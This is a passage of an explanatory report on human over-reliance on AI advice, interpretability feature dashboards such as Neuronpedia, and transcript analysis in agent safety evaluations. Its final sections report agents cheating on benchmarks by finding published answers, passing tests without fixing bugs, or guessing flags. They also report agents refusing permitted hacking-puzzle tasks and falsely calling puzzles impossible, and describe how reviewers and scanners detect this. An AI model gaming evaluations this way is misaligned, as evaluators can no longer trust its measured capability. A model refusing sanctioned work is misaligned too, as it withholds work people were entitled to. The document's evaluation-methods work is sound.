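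### How much explanations add to advice

The lack of a clear gain in accuracy is fairly typical of this research. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. On average, people who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

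Haag found no significant difference between explanations that showed feature importance, similar examples, or what would have to change for a different prediction. Studies with a higher risk of bias in their methods tended to report larger benefits, so even the small average gain may be an overestimate.

A small gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people have become better at judging advice. Suppose an explanation persuades people to accept the AI's advice in ten more cases out of every 100, and the AI is right in seven of those ten. They gain seven correct decisions and lose three, so their accuracy rises by four percentage points. Simply telling them to disagree with the AI less often would have produced the same gain. If the AI later becomes less accurate, for example because the cases change, the same habit will make their decisions worse.

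### Following suggestions while exploring data

The experiments described so far gave people one case at a time and a yes-or-no question. Analysts exploring a dashboard more often have to decide where to look next, and an AI can help with that too. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) studied this with 500 people and an interactive map that showed 2,000 social media posts as dots in a fictional city during an epidemic. Participants had up to ten minutes to find posts about illness. They could search and filter the posts, hover over a dot to read one, and click to flag it for investigation.

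For most participants, an AI learned from the posts they had flagged and suggested others. Some saw its suggestions as plain dots. Others also saw how confident the AI was, the word that had most influenced it, or both. Two control groups worked without suggestions. Ha and colleagues also varied the difficulty by changing the share of posts about illness, to about 36% in the easy version and 9% in the hard one.

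People accepted more suggestions in the hard version, although the AI was less accurate there. Showing the AI's confidence or the key word did not significantly change how many suggestions people used or how much they trusted the AI. People who trusted it more tended to rely on it more.

Using more suggestions on the hard task, which Ha and colleagues describe as over-reliance, can be sensible. Someone who opened posts at random would find a relevant one 36% of the time in the easy version and 9% in the hard one. If 60% of the suggestions are relevant in the easy version and 40% in the hard one, they are 1.7 times as good as chance on the easy task and 4.4 times as good on the hard one. An analyst looking for rare cases therefore has more to gain from an AI, even a less accurate one.

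This justifies opening a suggested post, but not flagging it unread. Participants could have checked every suggestion quickly by hovering over its dot. The AI also treated each flag as a sign of what the person was looking for, so a wrong flag could lead to more wrong suggestions.

People who used suggestions throughout the task looked at more posts and a wider variety of them. This is encouraging, since an AI could keep showing people more of the same. But participants chose how much to use the suggestions, and energetic people may both explore more and click on more suggestions.

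### Making advice easier to check than to ignore

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work. If so, an explanation should help when it makes checking much quicker than doing the task alone. Ha and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were larger and harder.

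Mazes suit this remedy unusually well. Solving a large maze can take minutes, but checking a suggested path takes seconds, because a mistake shows up as a wall across the path. A SHAP chart for a loan applicant doesn't allow such a check, because even a careful reader can't tell from it whether the applicant will repay.

Claims on a dashboard for analysing models are often easy to check, like a route through a maze and unlike a prediction about a loan. If an assistant states that a model makes most of its errors on long questions, the page can link the statement to those questions and a count of the errors. A viewer could then check the claim faster than they could read a long explanation of it. This would not help with claims about the future or about cases outside the data, because the page has no records of them.

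Nguyen and colleagues propose a stricter version for security work, in which the operator would have to match a low-confidence claim from the AI to a particular trend in a chart before acting on it. They have not tested this, and an operator with hundreds of alerts might soon learn to click through the extra step.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people think before the AI can influence them. Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs in 2021. One delayed the AI's advice, another showed it only on request, and the third required people to make their own decision first. According to Spillner and colleagues' 2025 paper, these designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

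Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested the third design by itself and got the opposite result. Their 298 participants judged whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. Half made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion and then decided again, while the other half saw the suggestion immediately. In each half, some people also saw a static explanation that highlighted the three most important features. The AI was right about 11 students and wrong about 4.

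Participants accepted about half of the AI's errors, judging by their average agreement and accuracy. Those who had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion accepted significantly more errors, with odds about 1.6 times as high. For example, if people who saw the suggestion immediately accepted 45% of the errors, those who decided first would accept about 57%. Explanations did not significantly change this.

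Spillner and colleagues were surprised that people who had already worked out an answer seemed more open to the AI's view, since they might be expected to defend their own. The experiment has limits that could matter here. Participants had nothing to gain from being right, the researchers had scripted the AI's answers, and the figure for over-reliance depends on just four errors. Spillner and colleagues also cite two studies that are more favourable to deciding first. In one, veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with an AI, and in the other, deciding first made people's decisions more accurate.

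The loan experiment fits the less optimistic view. All participants decided before seeing the AI's advice, yet every group still accepted at least 70% of the AI's errors. Deciding first may help some people in some tasks, but it is not enough to prevent over-reliance.

Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people for a decision both before and after the advice. If asking for a first decision makes people more likely to accept errors, these experiments may overstate how much people over-rely on tools that show the advice immediately.

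Explanations also affected trust differently in the two halves of the experiment. Among people who decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, those given explanations reported slightly more trust than those without (3.34 compared with 3.20 on a five-point scale). Among people who saw the suggestion immediately, those given explanations reported slightly less (3.09 compared with 3.25). Researchers using only one of these procedures could have concluded that explanations raise trust, or that they lower it. Across the whole sample, trust was only weakly related to how often people followed the AI (a correlation of 0.25).

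Spillner and colleagues suggest asking for a first decision only when the AI has low confidence, which would save time on routine cases. They have not tested this, and it depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. In the loan experiment, the AI was highly confident in two of its three errors, because the researchers had deliberately included confident mistakes.

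## Feature dashboards in interpretability research

The dashboards described so far mostly show a model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, use similar dashboards to inspect one small part of a language model at a time. Nobody has a verified account of what such a part does, so a dashboard that looks convincing is hard to check.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers at every layer. Researchers call each position in the list a neuron and the number at that position its activation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

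A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate the concepts mixed together in the list of numbers a model computes for each token. It converts that list into a much longer one in which almost every number is zero, then rebuilds the original from it. It is trained to rebuild the original accurately while using few non-zero numbers. In one set-up described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), about 2,300 numbers per token become 73,728, of which between 80 and 320 are non-zero at a time. Researchers call the entries in the longer list features, and hope that each one matches a single concept.

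### What a feature page shows

The main public collection of these pages is Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by the engineer Johnny Lin. Its search covers 50 million features and similar items, from models such as Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The AI company Anthropic designed the original dashboards, and Neuronpedia adopted a public copy of the design, according to Lin and Bloom (2024), in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. A typical page has four parts:

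- the texts that activate the feature most strongly, with the relevant tokens highlighted;
- a histogram of how often the feature is active at each strength;
- the words that the feature makes the model more or less likely to write next;
- a short label, usually written by another language model and sometimes scored for accuracy.

The page also lets a viewer type in new text and see whether it activates the feature. A separate tool lets them strengthen the feature and see how the model's writing changes.

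One feature on Neuronpedia is labelled "phrases related to website features and user engagement". Its page draws on 24,576 texts of 128 tokens each and gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.006%. If that figure comes from the same texts, the feature was active on about 190 of the 3.1 million tokens. The promoted words include the web programming terms "Href" and "onLoad", but most of the others have no obvious connection with websites.

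The software finds the promoted words by multiplying the feature's direction (its pattern across the model's original numbers) by the table the model uses to score possible next words. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes labelling software, treats these words as evidence of the feature's effect and includes them when prompting a model to label the feature. The calculation omits the feature's effects through later layers.

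The older labelling method gave a language model only the strongest examples. A newer method also uses the words a feature promotes, but the Neuronpedia post introducing it acknowledges that automatic labelling often fails. One failed label, for a Gemma 3 feature, consists of the labelling model's notes on how to write a label. A reader would notice that failure at once, but might miss a wrong label that is neatly phrased.

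### Sharing a feature

Every feature page on Neuronpedia has its own web address, so a colleague who opens the link sees the same feature of the same model. Users can also collect features in a list or embed a page in an article. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and steering runs, and users can reopen them from a link. It doesn't save one-off tests of whether some text activates a feature, so anyone who reports such a test needs to give the exact text.

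The label is less permanent than the address because users can add their own explanations, vote on existing ones and request a new machine label. A paper that relies on a label should therefore record its wording and the model that wrote it. The stored data can be downloaded, which gives some protection if the website closes.

### Ten texts out of a million

If a page shows the ten strongest examples from a million texts, the viewer sees 0.001% of the data. Suppose a feature is active in 2,000 of those texts. The 200 strongest are about baseball, and the other 1,800 are about other kinds of contest, from elections to cooking competitions. A viewer who sees ten examples about baseball could reasonably label the feature "baseball", which is wrong for 90% of the texts in which it is active. The histogram would show that most activations are weaker than those on the page, but not what the weaker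 texts are about.

Looking at the strongest examples first makes sense because a stronger activation usually has a larger effect on the model. But 1,800 weak activations may together affect the model more than 200 strong ones do.

A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which texts the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model from Google. On text from the question website Quora, the examples that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of examples suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated.

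The researchers then tested whether this was typical. Annotators read fixed lists of ten sentences and looked for a pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random selection. Some lists came from a "random direction", an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for one neuron | 25 | 80% |
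| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, BERT neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text. Random directions looked just as meaningful as the neurons, so a clear pattern in ten examples is poor evidence that a neuron is special. The researchers' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours that resemble each other.

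Some of the patterns were real. For 1.9% of the tested pairs of neurons and common words, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections of text. That would almost never happen by chance. The study is old and small, and it used BERT's summary of a whole sentence instead of activations on single tokens. But its advice to check a proposed meaning on several collections still applies to the newer dashboards.

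### Testing machine-written labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone and comparing the predictions with the real ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 labels from the top-scoring 0.6%, all with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1.

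One study tested neuron labels using sentences written to fit each label and sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the activating sentences fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also activated on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

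An inaccurate label can score well because OpenAI's test used only ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can expose the mistake only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is about 0.5%.

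Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of some neurons with the values they had on a prompt about the year 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer no more often than neurons chosen at random.

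Besides the problem with the labels, the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. They suspect that the model represents most concepts across many neurons, which is a major argument for replacing neurons with features from sparse autoencoders.

### Convincing features from an untrained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good label scores show that a feature reflects something the model has learned. They took models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, which leaves a model unable to write a sensible sentence. They trained sparse autoencoders on both the real and the random versions, then had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder and score the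 labels.

The scores were often similar, and for the largest model they overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest models had clearly lower scores. As a further control, the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

Even in a random model, the word "cat" is first represented by the same list of numbers every time, and the random layers always process that list in the same way. A sparse autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active on "cat". The label "the word cat" then scores highly because it is correct, although the model has learned nothing about cats.

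The experiment shows that a tidy dashboard page and a high-scoring label are not enough evidence that a feature reflects learned computation. It does not show that the labels are wrong or that features from trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the second conclusion. They also found a difference that the scores did not capture. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

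Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead, fixing some of its values at or near their random starting points. The average label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They also built artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%, although all four reproduced the data fairly well. Finding features in real models may be easier or harder, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

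These experiments tested displays and scores, but not the judgment of the people who use them. *Neural Transparency* (2025) addresses overtrust more directly by showing ordinary users a visualisation of how the instructions given to a chatbot change its internal activations. Afterwards, users trusted the system more but were no more confident that they could predict what it would do. The researchers see this as a sign that the display did not make people overconfident. However, the result does not rule out overtrust, because users' trust rose without their feeling better able to predict the system's behaviour.

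### Looking beyond the strongest examples

One remedy is to sample texts from the whole range of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that labels scored much lower on random text than on the usual mixture, which includes the strongest examples. Features from sparse autoencoders still did better than the alternatives on random text.

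Recent studies often compromise by testing some weaker activations while still favouring stronger ones. For each of 100 neurons, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model write a label and then use it to classify 20 new texts, ten with the neuron active and ten without. Texts with stronger activations were more likely to be chosen for the active ten. The researchers also made dashboards by hand for 20 neurons.

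*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of one study, in which people rate labels across the full range of activations, from $108,000 to $720. It did this by choosing the most informative inputs and combining several people's ratings more efficiently. It tested neurons in image models, so the savings may differ for text.

If a feature really has several meanings, a single label can't describe it, however well the texts are chosen. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts the activating texts into clusters and labels each cluster separately. On the imaginary baseball page, a viewer would see the labels "elections" and "cooking competitions" too.

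### Scoring labels on new text

Testing a feature's label on unseen text helps only if the text includes cases where the label mispredicts the feature's activity. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the data, the label "the name Tom" will get a perfect score on new texts from the same source. In an informal check of some of their own features, the researchers found that about half the labels were almost exactly right and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

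In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such cases without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. Of 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on at most half of the new texts. Human raters, who did not know where each text came from, compared some of the new texts that had not activated the feature with the originals and judged 79% of them indistinguishable. They gave the same rating to 83% of genuine activating texts, so poor imitations do not explain the failures.

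A safety team that used one of those 82 features to detect harmful requests could miss half of them, even though the feature's dashboard page looked excellent. The true share of unreliable features may be higher than 6%, because the researchers excluded nearly 80% of the features they had sampled, which were either rare or needed a long context.

An AI agent can also search for counterexamples. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-5 proposes several explanations of a feature and designs tests for them. The evaluation partly tests whether new text written to fit an explanation activates the feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle of guessing, testing and revising. Both methods are closer to how a careful person would use the live test box on a feature page than to writing a label from a fixed list. Labels that language models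 write for agents' transcripts also need checking.

Feature scores can be unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing the collection of texts, the random choice of examples, the labelling model or the wording of the label. On one model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation in one common score, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores stayed fairly steady, but on three of the four scores they tested, the top ten features from two random choices of examples overlapped about as little as expected by chance.

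A researcher who picks the ten highest-scoring features for a paper may be picking features that scored high by chance, much as a dashboard user may pick a topic where one model leads by chance. The study used 10,000 short text snippets, and a larger sample would probably give more stable rankings. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring under different conditions before comparing autoencoders.

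A simple rule can even get a high score without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, analysed stored tests from Neuronpedia in which a language model was given a label and some texts with certain tokens marked, and had to judge whether the marked tokens fitted the label. The software had put an average of 3.6 marks on the wrong examples and 1.9 on the right ones. A rule that counted the marks was right 97% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models. This rule was given the number of marks on the wrong examples. A version that inferred this number from the marks was still right 90% of the time on 500 other features, compared with 84% for the language models.

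An accuracy of 84% is much less impressive when a rule that ignores the label does better. But Chen did not find that the language models were counting marks, and removing the clue hardly changed the accuracy of one of them. Nor did the study show that published rankings of features are wrong. Shuffling the labels between features and scoring them again is a useful check. With another scoring model, on texts without these clues, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.33 for the real labels and 0.01 for the shuffled ones, so that model was clearly using the labels.

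Neuronpedia had stored the language models' verdicts but not which tokens the software had marked. Chen could reconstruct the marks because the code and activations were public and the code always used the same random seed.

Other researchers depend on these labels. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used Neuronpedia to interpret features in a summary-grading model that distinguish good summaries from bad ones. A single small language model wrote all the labels, and 36% of the labelled features were apparently about topics unrelated to judging text. Those features may be irrelevant, or their labels may be wrong, and readers cannot tell which from the labels alone.

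### Changing the feature

Even a perfect label for when a feature is active does not show what the feature does. As *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out, that requires changing the feature and measuring what happens to the model. The usual method, steering, adds the feature's direction to the model's numbers while it writes:

new numbers = old numbers + strength × direction

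If the label is "baseball" and the feature has that effect, a steered recipe for soup should start to mention baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used this test in *Steering LLMs?* to compare Neuronpedia labels with labels drawn from the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts. They matched each feature to the tag that best fitted the posts where it was active, instead of asking a language model for a label. Answers steered with the features they chose matched the tags much more often than answers steered with random features matched their Neuronpedia labels. Part of the improvement came from choosing better features, because the chosen features also did better than random ones when both were tested against their Neuronpedia labels. The language model that judged the answers sometimes gave no credit for a topic that was plainly there.

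Steering a feature at only one strength can also mislead researchers about what it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of a small Qwen model whose strongest examples were disclaimers, such as a chatbot mentioning that it is an AI. Without steering, the model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a moderate positive strength, it often answered in the voice of a thoughtful philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At double that strength, the disclaimers disappeared.

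Testing features one at a time can also miss their combined effects. Suppressing any one of three related features left the model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at once filled 7 of 72 answers with meaningless placeholders. Random changes of a similar size did this to only 6 of 2,400 answers, so the damage depended on which features the researchers suppressed, not just on the size of the change.

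Neuronpedia's steering tool lets users set the steering strength and random seed and share the result by link. A researcher who proposes a label for a feature could therefore publish the feature's ten strongest examples alongside steering runs at several strengths, including runs with a random direction for comparison.

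## Reading AI agents' transcripts in safety evaluations

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The transcript of one attempt can contain hundreds of messages, much more text than the short snippets that language models read when they label features. Evaluators therefore use language models to search the transcripts, and then look at the results on a dashboard.

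### What a pass rate leaves out

Evaluators usually report a pass rate, the share of tasks that an agent solves. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives several reasons to look beyond the pass rate. An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, refuses the task or runs into a software bug. Two agents with the same pass rate can also differ in ways that matter for safety, for instance if one misreports its progress.

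The institute's case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), covers 6,390 attempts at hacking puzzles. Nine models from two developers each tried 71 puzzles ten times. In these capture-the-flag tasks, the agent must find and submit a secret string of characters (the flag). The institute anonymises the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once.

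Staff read a selection of failed attempts, then used ordinary code to measure all the transcripts. The transcripts' lengths revealed the most serious problem. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this apology into the tool for submitting flags, the tool rejected it as a wrong answer, and B4 entered it again. B4 used the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

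B4's pass rate was therefore a poor measure of its ability. If an agent refuses on 30% of attempts and solves 40% of the rest, its pass rate is 28%. Anyone who got around the refusals would have a considerably more capable hacking tool than that pass rate indicated. UK AISI thinks B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but did not rerun it to check.

Other models gave up more gradually. On puzzles they failed to solve, B1, B2 and B3 spent 20–60% of their messages saying the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. A1 wrote a long resignation letter that began "My dearest friend".

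Those percentages came from a language model, GPT-4.1, which read each message separately and judged whether it contained a particular statement. Covering ten failed attempts by each of the nine models cost about £30 per statement. When the institute first gave GPT-4.1 whole transcripts, the answers were less reliable. The institute spot-checked the message-level answers and then, to keep the write-up readable, treated them as accurate.

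### How CAISI found cheating

Refusals make an agent look less capable than it is, while cheating makes it look more capable. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it.

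| Benchmark | How the agent cheated | Successful cases | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found a published answer online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 2 by o3 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 5 by o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (15 security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | Several models | 4.8% |

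People at CAISI confirmed every successful case, so false alarms should be rare, but the search may have missed some cheating, so the shares are lower bounds. Most are tiny, but the one for CVE-Bench is large enough to distort a result. If agents passed 20% of the time on that benchmark, cheating would account for about a quarter of their successes.

Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag on at least one puzzle, and some did so in most attempts, but no guess was right.

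CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search for cheating in AI agents' transcripts. Three language models reviewed each transcript. They were also given the agent's original score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. Each reviewer gave its confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A case counted as a detection if the average confidence was at least 5.

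Reviewers who weren't given the intended solution often reported legitimate ways of finding a flag as cheating, and struggled to tell from the transcript alone whether the agent had succeeded, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. CAISI deliberately started with "overzealous" reviewers, then refined the instructions to reduce false alarms. This order is sensible because a person can discard false alarms but never sees the cases that the reviewers miss.

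The search led CAISI to run its coding tests offline and to state the rules of its tasks more clearly. The clearer rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms, presumably because reviewers no longer had to guess what the agent was allowed to do.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis tried to cheat on some of its hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure includes failed attempts, so it isn't comparable with CAISI's figures, which count only successful cheating. UK AISI has people review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in them.

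### From a question to an answer in Docent

CAISI built its own review system, but evaluators can also use ready-made tools such as Docent, from the research organisation Transluce. More than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and government evaluators, according to Transluce's *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*.

Transluce worried that coding agents make subtle mistakes when they analyse data, such as cherry-picking examples, and that these mistakes are not visible in the final report. Docent therefore has the coding agent write an analysis plan, which a person can inspect on a web page. The plan consists of query steps, which select, group or count records in a database, and reading steps, which give the selected records to a language model to summarise or judge.

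In a demonstration, Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) examines whether any agents cheated on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that tests agents' ability to complete recent code changes from GitHub projects.

1. A person asked the coding agent Claude Code to score the attempts for possible cheating.
2. Claude Code wrote a short script. Its query selected attempts that had passed, sorted them by ID number and kept the first 200.
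3. The script also defined a reading step, in which GPT-5.5 would judge each attempt against a description of suspicious behaviour and answer in a fixed format.
4. Docent displayed the query and the full prompt, and waited for the person to approve the reading step.
5. After approval, Docent makes a separate request to GPT-5.5 for each attempt and puts the answers in a table. Claims come with citations to the passages they rely on.

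The whole exercise took about 15 minutes, and Transluce found instances of cheating.

Docent assigns ID numbers at random, so the first 200 are effectively a random sample, and anyone who repeats the query on the same collection gets the same 200. The sample is large enough to find common kinds of cheating, but if only 1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, there would be a 13% chance that the sample contained none (0.99²⁰⁰). The query left out failed attempts, so the result does not cover agents that tried to cheat without success.

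Docent can also compare models. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's attempts and 29% of the older one's. This conclusion is easier to check than a verdict on cheating because it depends on a count of time-outs rather than on a model's interpretation of the agent's intentions.

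Docent users can read every query and prompt, open the transcripts behind each row, and approve or hold back reading steps. To edit a step or sort the results table, they have to ask the coding agent (Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the tool's documentation). Queries run without approval by default, and users can set Docent to approve reading steps automatically. Users who turn on automatic approval still have a record to check later, but may never look at it.

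A citation lets the viewer check one of the model's claims in seconds, but it doesn't reveal what the model missed. If GPT-5.5 overlooked cheating in an attempt, the table would show no cheating for that attempt, and the viewer could find the mistake only by reading the transcript.

Transluce also warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to come up with a difference even if there isn't a valid one. It advises having the model rate each transcript separately and then comparing the ratings. For example, someone who suspects that one agent spends less time exploring files could have the model estimate that time for every attempt and plot the results. Asking many such questions still produces chance findings, as on any dashboard.

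### Seven steps with Inspect Scout

UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. CAISI mentions in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it advised on the tool's features. Scout runs scanners, which UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes as functions that turn part of a transcript into a readable result. A scanner can search for particular words or ask a language model a question. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and commands that fail because a tool is missing.

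In April 2026, researchers from both institutes and several other organisations published a method for using such tools. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, illustrate it with a model that had done unexpectedly badly on Cybench:

1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether they could trust the low score.
2. Prepare the transcripts. They removed empty and incomplete attempts, which left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
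3. Explore them. Reading some low-scoring attempts showed that agents had declined to take key steps, sometimes calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways.
4. Refine the question. "Why did the agent fail?" became a question about whether refusals had caused the failures.
5. Develop a scanner. The researchers asked a language model to sort attempts into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries).
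6. Validate the scanner by comparing its answers with human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to repeat the refused attempts or compare refusals between models.

An early version of the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to explain its job more clearly. They also recommend making a scanner cite the relevant messages, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript.

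How much of a transcript the scanner should read depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues suggest breaking up long transcripts, which fits UK AISI's experience with GPT-4.1. But their refusal scanner reads each transcript in full, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. A scanner that read single messages could not distinguish a partial refusal from a critical one.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

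To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. The sample should include every category, some uncertain cases, and transcripts that the scanner did not flag, since only those can reveal what it misses. People should not see the scanner's labels before assigning their own. One careful person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether a command failed. For a subjective one, such as whether an answer is harmful, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several people and measuring how well they agree.

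The comparison gives two main figures. Recall is the share of real cases that the scanner catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are real. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On 400 samples, the refusal scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent had refused, and it chose the correct category out of four 99.0% of the time. These are excellent results for a fairly easy question. However, the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model and then gives the score for Sonnet 4. It also describes the validation set as 25% of the data, although 400 is about a third of 1,247. One researcher labelled all the samples, and the paper doesn't mention whether that person could see the scanner's answers.

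The researchers also used the validation set to improve the scanner. They noticed that some agents gave up by claiming that a puzzle was unsolvable, added this to the definition of an indirect refusal, and ran the scanner on the same set again. A scanner is likely to score too favourably on samples that were used to improve it, so a fresh set would give a fairer estimate.

By the usual formula, an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 samples is possible only if the scanner made a single mistake and at least 200 of the samples were refusals, which leaves at most 200 ordinary transcripts. Even if the scanner raised no false alarms on these, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Such a rate hardly matters when half the transcripts contain refusals, but it matters much more when the behaviour is rare.

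### How a rare behaviour comes to look common

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% contain cheating. A scanner catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No cheating | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The dashboard shows 585 cases of dishonesty, almost six times the true number, and only 15% of them are real. There are 99 honest transcripts for every dishonest one, so the scanner flags far more honest transcripts than dishonest ones, even though its error rates seem low.

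This problem may not show up in a validation set. If the evaluator tests the same scanner on 100 transcripts with cheating and 100 without, it flags 95 transcripts, 90 of them correctly. That gives a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92, compared with 15% and 0.26 on the full collection. Dubois and colleagues rightly recommend samples with plenty of rare cases, because otherwise there would be too few to measure recall. But the evaluator then has to recalculate precision for the real mix of transcripts before putting a count on a dashboard.

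False alarms also make differences between models look smaller. If a second model cheats in 2% of its 10,000 attempts, the scanner flags 670 attempts. The second model cheats twice as often as the first, but its bar on the chart is only 15% taller.

An evaluator who knows the scanner's error rates can estimate the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

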